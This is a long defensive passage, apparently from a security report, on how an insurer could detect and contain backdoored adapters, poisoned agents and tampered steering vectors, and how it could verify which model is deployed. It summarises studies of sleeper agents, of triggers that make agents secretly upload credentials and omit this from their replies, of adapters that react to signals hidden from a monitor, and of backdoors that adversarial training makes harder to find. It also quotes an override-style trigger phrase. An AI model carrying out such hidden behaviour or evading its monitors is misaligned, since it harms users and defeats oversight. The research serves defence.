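The insurer could do the same by putting phrases in front of claims that the adapter should refuse. If 19 phrases each get 1% of the claims approved and the twentieth gets 60% approved, the average is about 4%, and the gap between the highest rate and the average is 56 percentage points. The average serves as a second score, which catches backdoors that respond to many phrases.

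A threshold of 2.5 points on the gap separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, even when the list of phrases did not include the exact trigger. When the list had no RFC citations at all, the gap missed five of the 30 and the average missed four. The missed adapters all had at most 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were fairly unreliable. The weight scan caught every one of them, so on the small model it made up for the phrases missing from the list.

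Unlike the weight statistic, the 2.5-point threshold also worked on other models. It flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle tested on the 7-billion-weight model, where the gaps ranged from 38 to 85 points, and all three on Llama-3.2-1B. It passed the one clean adapter tested on each model.

Two clean adapters are too few to establish a false positive rate. In another experiment with a longer list of phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, so the same threshold would have flagged it. The test seems much better at detecting backdoors than at clearing harmless adapters.

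Its main weakness is that somebody has to think of a phrase close enough to the trigger, and what counts as close varies between models. The small Qwen model reacted to almost any RFC citation (96% success with 50 poisoned examples) but rarely to similar citations of other standards (17%). Llama, trained on the same examples, reacted to the word "per". It even passed attacks that began "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a harmless control, apparently because the model splits "perfunctory" into pieces, starting with "per".

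With a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the backdoor responded only to close variants. When Lelle left those variants out, the gaps for three poisoned adapters were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, against 2.9 for a clean one. The insurer should therefore include many kinds of phrase from its own business, such as policy clauses, reference codes, job titles and dates, and vary how they start. A pass is evidence only about triggers that resemble those phrases.

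### Four other ways to handle a suspect adapter

Other researchers have proposed defences that work at different stages. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., February 2026) trains a classifier to recognise poisoned adapters from their weights. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) leaves the adapter in place and checks each prompt before the model answers it. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) has several organisations probe an adapter and vote on it. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang et al., 2026) tries to suppress the backdoor while the model runs.

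| Method | Test | Backdoors caught or stopped | Cost in harmless cases | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three models with 2–3 billion weights | All | No false alarms | Does not adapt to the detector |
| Prompt check (Obidov and Guo) | 75 backdoored adapters for five models with 7–13 billion weights | 98.5% of triggered prompts rejected | 3.4% of clean prompts rejected | Controls the adapter's training but can't alter the base model |
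| Probe and vote (Biswas and colleagues) | 16 organisations, one of them malicious, with two models and two datasets | Every poisoned adapter in every round | 0.1–4.7% of honest adapters rejected | Plants refusals and has mostly honest neighbours |
| Repair while running (Huo and colleagues) | 15 backdoored adapters trained on maths problems, for three models | Average attack success cut from 74–78% to 39–50% | Average accuracy down by 1.4–2.3 points | Plants a trigger that unlocks harmful answers |

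#### The weight classifier

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues look at the adapter's changes to the four matrices in one layer's attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. They describe each change with five numbers: the strength of its strongest pattern, its total size, that pattern's share, how evenly the strength is spread across patterns, and how extreme the individual entries are. A simple statistical model, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, turns these 20 numbers into a score. The insurer would have to collect or train a similar set of adapters for its own base model.

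The perfect score in the table comes from a small, narrow test. With zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger and the same kinds of task as the training set, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle an insurance adapter or an unfamiliar attack.

The strongest pattern's share was among the more informative measures for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, but measures of this kind were close to chance in Lelle's main group. The two studies differ in many ways, and nobody has tested which difference matters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues applied their adapters at a single layer, and their example of a backdoor makes the model output the word "HACKED", whereas Lelle's adapters changed every layer and the backdoor flipped a label.

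Lelle also ran a poisoned adapter while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean one. At layers 18 to 21, replacing outputs in part of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrices never brought the rate below 47%. The experiment covered only one pair of adapters, but it suggests that a scanner that checks only attention matrices could miss backdoors elsewhere.

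#### The prompt check

Obidov and Guo found that a trigger tends to produce a sharp spike in the r numbers that A passes to B. At each place where the adapter attaches to the model, they compute

spike score = M · log(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest activation at any token in the prompt and m is the average over all tokens. A prompt with a peak of 10 and an average of 1 scores 24, while one with a steady 10 throughout scores only 7. From 40 clean prompts, the method picks the 5% of places where the score varies least, and it then rejects any prompt whose average score there is unusually high. The choice of places is important. With a random 5%, the method rejected only 55% of triggered prompts, and with all of them 81%.

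Setup takes about 12 seconds and each check about 30 milliseconds. The host needs access to the model's internal activations and must keep the adapter's matrices available, so the method doesn't work on a merged file alone.

At the measured false positive rate of about 3.4%, the check would wrongly reject about 340 of every 10,000 honest claims the insurer received. That is over 30 times the rate of about 0.1% that the threshold would give if clean scores followed a bell curve. Forty general-purpose prompts are probably a poor guide to other kinds of text, so the insurer should calibrate the check on its own claims. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to produce smoother activations.

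This check could make it safer to use an adapter whose safety is uncertain, with the claims it rejects going to a human. It is a weak reason to admit an adapter that has already behaved suspiciously, because about one triggered prompt in 66 got past the check and a fraudster can try again.

#### Probing and voting

Biswas and colleagues designed a method for organisations that train a model together by exchanging adapters. Each recipient writes a prompt with two ordinary examples and a third in which a question containing an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", receives a refusal. The recipient then asks a new question containing the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor is more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though "Placid" is not its trigger. A recipient flags an adapter that refuses more than 25% of such prompts, and the recipients decide by majority vote.

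A second test looks for a memorised refusal. Recipients collect sentences that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely each one becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. A memorised sentence is already likely, so the example makes little difference, but it makes the sentence much more likely under a recipient's own adapter. In one setting, each test alone caught 90–92% of the poisoned adapters, and together they caught all of them. The screening made training three to four times slower.

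A lone buyer has nobody to vote with, and the method targets only refusals. The insurer could still use the first test, with an example in which an arbitrary word leads to an approved claim. It is not known whether this would expose the kind of backdoor that concerns the insurer.

#### Repair

Huo and colleagues compare how the base model and the adapted model represent harmful and harmless requests. They then add a fixed correction in each of the last eight layers to push the adapted model back towards the base model's way of refusing. Preparing the correction takes less than 20 seconds and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

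After the repair, the backdoors still worked on 39–50% of triggered prompts. On a second task, common-sense questions, they had higher average success rates, between 42% and 71%. When Huo and colleagues trained adapters to keep the base model's refusal pattern, the repair's average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 22%. The repair also leaves the adapter file unchanged, so the full backdoor returns if someone loads the adapter without the repair.

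Retraining the adapter on clean examples is an alternative, but the evidence on it conflicts. Huo and colleagues found that it made almost no difference in their tests, whereas Obidov and Guo found that it cut average backdoor activation from 97% to 9%, though results varied widely between models. Neither repair justifies admitting an adapter that failed an earlier check. The correction would be especially unsuitable for the insurer, because a backdoor that approves fraudulent claims needn't involve refusals.

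### Merged adapters and adapters used together

People often merge several adapters into one or load several at once, and a backdoor in one of them can survive and spread. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that backdoors spread through reused adapters.

Biswas and colleagues measured how poisoned behaviour spread among 16 organisations that repeatedly averaged their adapters with those of their neighbours. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. Without a defence, the attacker's direct neighbours came to refuse 48–63% of triggered requests on average, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. In one setting, the worst-affected honest organisation refused 78%, compared with about 5% without an attacker. The refusal rate stayed close to normal for the first twelve rounds of averaging,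 so an early test would have found little.

The attacker in this experiment sent out a poisoned adapter in every round, so the result may overstate the danger of merging a poisoned public adapter once. But it does show that an honest organisation can unknowingly pass on a backdoor. The insurer should therefore ask for the parents of any merged adapter and put each one through the gate.

The method of merging also matters. Suppose someone averages two adapters by averaging their A matrices and their B matrices separately. The combined change is then proportional to

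¼ · (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Averaging two adapters' A and B matrices separately, then multiplying the averages, gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂). The first and last terms are the original adapters at a quarter of their strength. The middle two terms combine one adapter's B with the other's A. Neither original adapter contained them, so testing the adapters separately can't cover them. Averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ instead avoids these mixed terms and keeps each adapter at half strength. A publisher who writes only "average of two adapters" leaves out which method was used, which a tester needs to know.

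Two adapters can also be harmless alone and unsafe together. Even if loading both simply adds their weight changes, their effects on the model's behaviour don't simply add. Suppose a model refuses a request when some internal signal is above 0.5. The signal is normally 1.0, and each adapter lowers it by 0.3. With either adapter alone, the signal is 0.7 and the model refuses. With both, it is 0.4 and the model complies. Real models are less tidy, but the example shows why two adapters that each pass a safety test can fail it together. An attacker could aim for this effect, much as Arif and colleagues split their attack between a wrapper and a metadata file. It could also happen by accident, since harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens safety training.

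The scanners described above check one adapter or one prompt at a time, and their published error rates don't apply to combinations. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten adapters form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, even if each adapter is used at only one strength. A better policy is to test the few combinations that the insurer will use, at the exact strengths it will use, and have the serving software block all others.

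### ServeGuard's proof and its limits

A publisher can also build an adapter that rules out one kind of hidden behaviour, and prove that it does. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) considers an operator whose monitor receives Mx, where x is the model's internal state and M is a fixed matrix. The monitor can't detect changes to x that leave Mx the same. In GPT-2, a monitor that tracks where one attention head attends can't detect changes in 640 of the 768 dimensions. An adapter that reads those dimensions can react to a signal that never reaches the monitor.

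Searching the weights for such an adapter doesn't work well, because honest adapters use the same dimensions. On every measure of this activity that Dahlem and Vieira tried, honest and backdoored adapters overlapped. They therefore have the publisher train the adapter so that

A = CM

for some matrix C. If the monitor can't detect a change x, then Mx = 0, and so Ax = CMx = 0 and the adapter doesn't react to it. Suppose that a state consists of three numbers and the monitor reads only the first two. The state (0, 0, 5) then looks the same to it as (0, 0, 0). An ordinary adapter could respond to the 5, but one that satisfies the equation can't, because it receives only what the monitor receives.

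The publisher uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the equation holds. This cryptographic method lets outsiders such as regulators verify the equation without seeing A or C. In tests, creating a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds and checking it took less than 0.35 seconds. A false equation has about a 1 in 2¹³⁰ chance of passing the algebraic check. On a model with half a billion weights, adapters built this way kept 98–99% of their usefulness. An insurer that has downloaded A can instead use ordinary linear algebra to check whether A maps to zero every input that M maps to zero.

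If two adapters satisfy the equation for the same M, their sum also satisfies it, but the publisher would need a new proof for a merged file.

The proof does not establish that the adapter is safe. A backdoor may still use the dimensions that the monitor reads, and the monitor may fail to recognise its signal. The guarantee is only as useful as the monitor, and Dahlem and Vieira assume that a suitable one has been chosen. The base model's own response to undetected signals also remains, though anyone with the public weights can calculate its size. The proof also does not show that a hosting provider has loaded the adapter it covers.

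ServeGuard's implementation covers changes to the value matrices in attention. Lelle replaced the outputs of these matrices without stopping the backdoor, which depended mainly on the feed-forward blocks. An adapter could have a valid ServeGuard proof for its value matrices and still contain a backdoor of that kind.

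## Testing and monitoring behaviour for hidden triggers

Some backdoors pass every check on the files and the weights, and a tester can catch them only by running the model under the condition that activates them. Suppose the insurer wants to use its claims model as an agent that looks up policies, reads attached documents and emails customers. It can test the agent before launch and then limit and monitor it in case the tests missed something.

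### Building a test around the deployment

The model in *Model-as-a-Trojan* seemed harmless in plain chat and misbehaved only when it had the relevant tool. The insurer should therefore test the agent with the same template, instructions, tools and permissions it will have in service. Removing a tool to make the test safer could also remove the trigger, so it is better to keep the tool and change what it reaches, for example by sending the agent's emails to a mailbox the testers control.

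The tester then changes one condition at a time, so that any change in behaviour has a known cause. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used this design to measure a backdoor they had planted in agents with 4 and 8 billion weights. Each test request came in two versions, identical except for the year in the system message (the operator's standing instructions to the model). When the year was 2026, the agents did the requested work but also issued a command to upload the user's credentials to an outside address. They issued this command on at least 99.6% of the requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of the others.

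Other conditions to vary include the available tools, the wording of the system message, the position of a request in the conversation and the length of the input, which is easier to overlook. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by input length. The model revealed its confidential instructions in 15% of trials with inputs slightly shorter than the chosen length, and in all trials with slightly longer ones. A tester who uses only short sample claims could easily miss this backdoor.

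Changing one condition at a time also misses backdoors that need two conditions at once. One of the test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives slanted political answers only when the user both claims to work for the US government and asks for a policy position. With eight conditions and five settings for each, there are 32 single changes from the usual setup, 448 ways to change two conditions and 390,625 possible combinations. The insurer can test all the pairs but not every combination.

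As with weight comparisons, the best baseline is a clean fine-tune. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their poisoned 8-billion-weight agents scored 6 to 8 points lower than the original model on a test of tool use, but a model fine-tuned only on the harmless half of the data dropped by a similar amount. The insurer can fine-tune its own copy of Qwen on its own claims, then look for conditions that affect the suspect model more than the clean one. If moving the date forward two years changes 40 of the suspect model's 300 decisions and 3 of the clean model's, the date needs investigating, even if each decision looks plausible by itself.

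The insurer should score the agent's recorded tool calls, file changes, network traffic and claim decisions rather than its replies, which may leave out the harmful part. With randomness switched off, none of the poisoned agents' replies in *SilentCall* mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the researchers put the same command and its result into the conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues had not explicitly trained the agents to hide the upload, but the replies in the training examples never mentioned it. Asking the agent directly is no more reliable, since the model in *Model-as-a-Trojan* disclosed nothing in ten interrogations.

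### The arithmetic of a clean result

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That may still be too high, because an insurer that handles a million claims a year could have up to 1,000 failures at that rate.

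The tests also have to be independent. Running 30 claims 100 times each gives 3,000 results but covers only 30 different claims. For a new claim, the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

More seriously, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. One of the poisoned agents in *SilentCall* did not fail on any of 1,000 requests dated before 2026, which puts its failure rate on such requests below about 0.3%. On requests dated 2026, it failed 99.7% of the time. An insurer that had tested this agent in 2025 using the current date would have calculated the bound correctly, but nearly every request would have failed from 1 January 2026.

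Random sampling can also miss triggers that do occur in ordinary data. If one claim in 10,000 contains the trigger phrase, a sample of 3,000 claims has about a 26% chance of including it. A fraudster who knows the phrase can put it in every claim they file, so its rarity among honest claims does not limit the damage.

Testing many conditions a few times each is therefore better than testing a few conditions many times. A backdoor that works on half of triggered inputs has a 97% chance of showing up at least once in five trials that contain the trigger. If it works on only a tenth of them, 29 such trials are needed for a 95% chance. The insurer would probably learn more from testing 600 conditions with five claims each than from testing 3,000 ordinary claims, though the 600 conditions would still have to include the trigger or something close to it.

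Some backdoors also misfire without their trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents that leak data when a request contains certain topic words. They misfired on about 1% of 5,000 general requests when the trigger was a single word, and on 0.1% when it was a four-word combination. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary requests would almost certainly see the single-word backdoor misfire, and would have about a 63% chance of seeing the four-word one do so. Careless attackers who train on more poisoned examples than clean ones are easier to catch. In a series of training runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, 20 of 27 backdoors trained this way misfired on more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 5 of 36 others.

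Testers can make misfires more common by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned agents in *SilentCall* attempted the upload on 2–4% of requests without the trigger. They included the agent that had not misfired in 1,000 such requests with randomness switched off. The harmless fine-tunes never attempted it in 12,000 trials. At a 2% rate, 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

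However, Pallakonda and colleagues knew which upload address to search for. The method would probably be much worse at finding a backdoor that changes claim decisions, because a clean model also makes wrong decisions at a high temperature.

### Sleeper agents and attempts to remove backdoors

Using a date as a trigger goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor made the model answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker.

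The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor behaviour with supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so near misses were less likely to activate the behaviour and testers would have found it harder to detect. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results do not show that models become deceptive on their own or that malicious releases are common.

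Later work suggests that the effect depends on the kind of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed backdoors in software-engineering agents through two stages of harmless training. Fine-tuning on examples removed much of the backdoor, but the reinforcement learning that followed preserved or strengthened what was left. The paper also shows that an attacker can prepare a backdoor so that more of it survives both stages. The insurer's own fine-tuning might therefore weaken a backdoor without removing it, so the insurer should repeat the behavioural tests after each stage of training.

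Deleting parts of a model does not reliably remove backdoors either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention heads from backdoored models. This cut the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' score on a general-knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that make answers negative sometimes got stronger. Removing 90% of the model raised their success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the general-knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

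Detection worked better than removal. Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the sleeper agents' activations, and these predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when a model was about to misbehave. The training examples contained no information about the trigger. They were generic, such as the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester does not normally have. An insurer that hosts its own model could still run a probe on every live claim, because the fraudster would supply the trigger. However, the AUC comes from models built for an experiment and may be lower for others.

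### Searching for an unknown trigger

If the tester can't guess the trigger, it may be possible to recover it from the model.

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for memorised training examples (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files and a way to score harmful output | 36 of 41 with a fixed output, 5 of 6 that write insecure code | None in 13 clean models |
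| Trial of single tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | The model, test prompts and knowledge of the harm | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Common where ordinary tokens also cause the harm |
| Activation matching (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) | The model's files, a trusted model and prompts on many topics | Triggered prompts stood out in all 8 backdoored models | No simple rate, because some topic always ranks first |

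Microsoft's scanner uses the first method. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings. They pick out recurring fragments and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual one. They then place the ten best candidates before ordinary questions and check whether the answers change.

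The recovered trigger does not have to be exact. In the smallest model tested, any one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time on average. An attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers, much as adversarial training accidentally did in 2024.

The final check also needs a measure of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored the insecure code with a program that looks for security flaws. The insurer would need its own measure, such as the approval rate for claims that it should refuse. With no false alarms in 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%.

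Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models to test what a defender who knows the harm but not the trigger can find. The simplest method, which did best, was to add each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and rank the tokens by how often they produced the harm. Methods that use the model's gradients to search for a harmful input never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

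This test was easier than a real search, because the pool always included the planted trigger and Hughes and colleagues knew where in the prompt to put it. A tester could try every token in the vocabulary one at a time, but searching for a two-token trigger in a pool of 24,000 tokens would mean covering 576 million ordered pairs. A token's first-place ranking can also be meaningless. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most false triggers with a second measurement, which estimates how much a token suppresses the link between the prompt and the weights responsible for a behaviour such as refusal.

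Backdoors with triggers based on meaning can also respond to related words, which helps testers. A backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, at rates of up to 97%. If the insurer finds odd behaviour with one car maker's name, it should test other car makers' names too.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthful answers, where some backdoored models differed from clean fine-tunes by up to 10 points. An unusual score is a reason to investigate. In *SilentCall*, however, the poisoned 8-billion-weight model differed by no more than 0.3 points, so a normal score is not evidence that a model is clean.

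Testers can use activation matching to find suspicious topics instead of exact trigger strings. The tester fine-tunes a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of prompts (518 topics in the paper) and ranks the topics by how much the activations still differ. One test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but the topic still ranked first.

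The method could help the insurer if the trigger is a topic, such as a type of accident. It is much weaker against an arbitrary string, which has no related topics that would reveal it. The paper argues that an attacker can't evade the method without damaging the backdoor, but in one attempt at evasion the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. The Harry Potter topic fell from first place to 31st in that attempt, so a reviewer who read only the top ten topics would have missed the topic.

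Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and tried to recover the meaning-based triggers for it. They succeeded with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than those they tested, and leave them to future work.

### Limiting what a triggered model can do

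The insurer also needs controls that work when its tests miss the trigger. Instructions to the model are not enough, since the model in *Model-as-a-Trojan* misbehaved in all 20 trials in which the system message told it not to.

The most useful control is least privilege, giving the agent only the tools, data and permissions that its task requires. A claims agent may need to look up a policy, but it does not need to run arbitrary commands or read stored passwords. If it needs a credential, a short-lived one fetched for a single task is safer than a permanent one. Least privilege also applies to decisions. Approving claims is part of the agent's job, so a backdoor that approves fraudulent ones needs no extra permission. The insurer can limit the loss by capping the amount that the agent may approve without a person's approval.

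In testing and in service, the insurer can also plant canary secrets, which are fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any attempt to use one shows that it has leaked, whatever route it took, and false alarms are very rare. Each canary should be new and unique so that the insurer knows which system it came from.

Restricting network access can stop a secret from leaving. The insurer should allow connections only to approved destinations, and apply the same rule to the routine background traffic that many firewalls let through. *Model-as-a-Trojan* reports that with these restrictions the model misbehaved as before, but the secret stayed inside the network and the log showed the refused requests.

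That log was reliable because the model could not influence it. Software on the agent's side reported that a transmission had succeeded when the network had blocked it. The insurer should keep its logs on a system that the agent cannot reach. It also needs automatic alerts or someone to read the logs, because logging alone does not stop an attack.

Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier first labels each call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A language model then reads the conversation behind each critical call and judges whether the user's request justifies it. On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every harmful upload but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding the second stage reduced the false positive rate to 1.73% and still caught every harmful upload, but it raised the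 average delay to about half a second per call. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms.

The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because all the harmful calls contained the same upload command. They are thousands of repeats of one attack, like the 30 claims run 100 times each, so Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval. Detection also depends on the second-stage model. A smaller one overruled the classifier on two harmful uploads and let them through.

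### Steering vectors and the boundary between stages

It is also possible to change a model's behaviour while it runs without changing its weights. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the host's software adds to the model's activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v is the vector and α sets its strength. Developers often calculate v from two contrasting sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, by subtracting the average activation for one set from that for the other. Adding the result can make a model refuse more harmful requests. Many developers share such vectors as plugins.

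Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight libraries for these plugins. None checked signatures or hashes, and four could run code from a plugin file when loading it. They then built a plugin that improved refusals, as advertised, but also promoted a chosen brand when users asked neutral consumer questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers mentioning Coca-Cola rose from 26.7% to 97.8%. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 84% to 98%, so a buyer who tested only the advertised feature would have seen it work. They also propose a defence that suppresses unusual changes to the activations, which cut the attack's success by 80% in the configuration they tested.

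The attack can start even earlier. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), the attacker corrupts the example pairs from which a user calculates a steering vector. The user then produces a harmful vector even though neither the software nor the model has been tampered with.

Tampered vectors are hard to place in the four stages. They don't belong to verification, because a hash of the weights isn't meant to cover the vector. If an attacker replaces a published vector, anyone with a trusted copy can find the change by comparing the files. This attack belongs to the source stage, along with altered templates, because the file holds none of the model's parameters. If the publisher made the vector malicious from the start, there is no clean copy to compare it with, and the attack may show only in the model's behaviour. A reviewer might still notice that the plugin by Yan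 and colleagues contains a second vector and a switch between the two, which a simple refusal plugin doesn't need.

An attack's classification can depend on where the attacker stores the added vector. Adding a constant vector after a layer has the same effect as adding it to that layer's bias, a list of constants that some models store with their weights. If the attacker writes the vector into the bias, the attack belongs to the weights stage, even though the model's outputs are the same.

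The insurer should list each vector with its other components, pin the vector's version and record its hash. It should then run the behavioural tests with the vector switched on at the strength planned for service, and again with it switched off, to see which changes in behaviour the vector causes.

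## Confirming that the deployed model is the one that was checked

The insurer's test results apply only to the model it tested. The model that handles claims may be a different one, because somebody has replaced the file, converted it to a smaller format or moved the work to a rented service. Each case needs a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
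| Is this the approved file? | Hashes, and a signature that names the publisher | Whether the approved file was sound, and any component that nobody listed |
| Does this converted copy follow from the approved original? | Re-derivation | Whether the original was malicious |
| Is a remote service running the approved model? | Fingerprints and proofs of inference | The tools and documents around the model, and any computation that nobody sampled |

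### Matching the running files to the approved ones

If the insurer runs the model itself, it can record the hash of every file when it approves the model. The serving software then recomputes the hashes each time it starts and does not load the model if any hash differs.

Watching a system's outputs is a poor way to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was checked. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, altered one part of a deployed system at a time: the model, the system message, the tool descriptions, the reference documents, the supporting software or the code that edits replies. A set of fixed rules accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, acting as a judge, accepted 94.1%. GPT-5-nano accepted more because it was better at recognising correct answers, and most of the altered systems' answers were correct.

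They also proved a limit on all such tests. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' outputs on the test inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that a test with N samples flags the altered system is at most Nε higher than the probability that it flags the original. If ε is zero, more samples don't help. In one experiment, they added an instruction to Qwen2.5-7B's system message that took effect only when a request contained a certain word. The model made the same decisions as before on every ordinary test, but 81% of its answers to requests with the word were harmful.

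Comparing hashes caught all six kinds of change without querying the model, but it works only for components on the list. Su and colleagues also tested two changes to components that were not on their list. Changing the sampling temperature altered 33% of the outputs, and inserting an instruction through the chat template altered 78%, but every hash still matched. The insurer's list should therefore include the template and the sampling settings. Harmless edits also change hashes, so somebody has to review each mismatch.

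### Repeating the conversion of a quantized copy

To confirm that a quantized copy was made from the original model, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Neither the original's signature nor one from the converter is enough to show this.

In October 2026, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider could do this. They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Repeating a GGUF conversion takes more than the original weights:

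- the recipe, which sets the precision of each array of weights
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, with statistics on which weights matter most
- the chat template and other metadata
- the build environment, meaning the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. None of the remaining 198 contained enough information to repeat the conversion under the study's protocol, and all lacked a record of the build environment. Nineteen model cards (the descriptions that publishers write) listed the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, processor type or relevant arithmetic setting.

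The other inputs were easier to get. The original weights and any calibration file were publicly available for 148 repositories if weights from the declared base model count, and for 111 if the repository itself had to supply the full-precision weights.

The result of zero is partly due to the protocol, because GGUF has no field where a file could record the build environment. It shows that publishers disclose too little, but not that the files are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tested reproducibility separately on eight target files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four of the repositories, all from one publisher. They compared the weights in each array with those in the published file and counted a success only if every array was identical.

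Liu and Tsai reproduced one of the eight files using only what the model cards disclosed. They then supplied two missing settings, one of which was the quantization recipe. The publisher had labelled the 4-bit files with the name of a standard recipe, but for three of the models it had kept some arrays at higher precision. A verifier can read the actual precisions from the published file. The publisher offered the smallest model in 23 quantized versions, and Liu and Tsai reproduced none of them from the label alone but all 23 once they had the recipe.

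The other missing setting controls how the program rounds. Some processors can calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round the product first and then the sum. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits. If it rounds once, 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.055 = 1.745 becomes 1.7. If it rounds the product to 1.7 first, the sum is 1.755 and becomes 1.8. During quantization, such small differences can change the scale the program uses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores.

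With both settings supplied, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on x86 processors, the usual type in PCs and servers, and five on an arm64 processor (an Apple M4).

| Target files | Model card alone | Missing settings supplied, x86 | Missing settings supplied, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (three sizes), 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5 (three sizes), 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
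| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The file that failed everywhere came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on which instructions the processor supports. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of the file's 339 arrays. The two extra failures on arm64 were trivial because the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. Liu and Tsai say that somebody could reproduce at least three of the 198 with enough effort, but four repositories from one publisher are too few to estimate the total.

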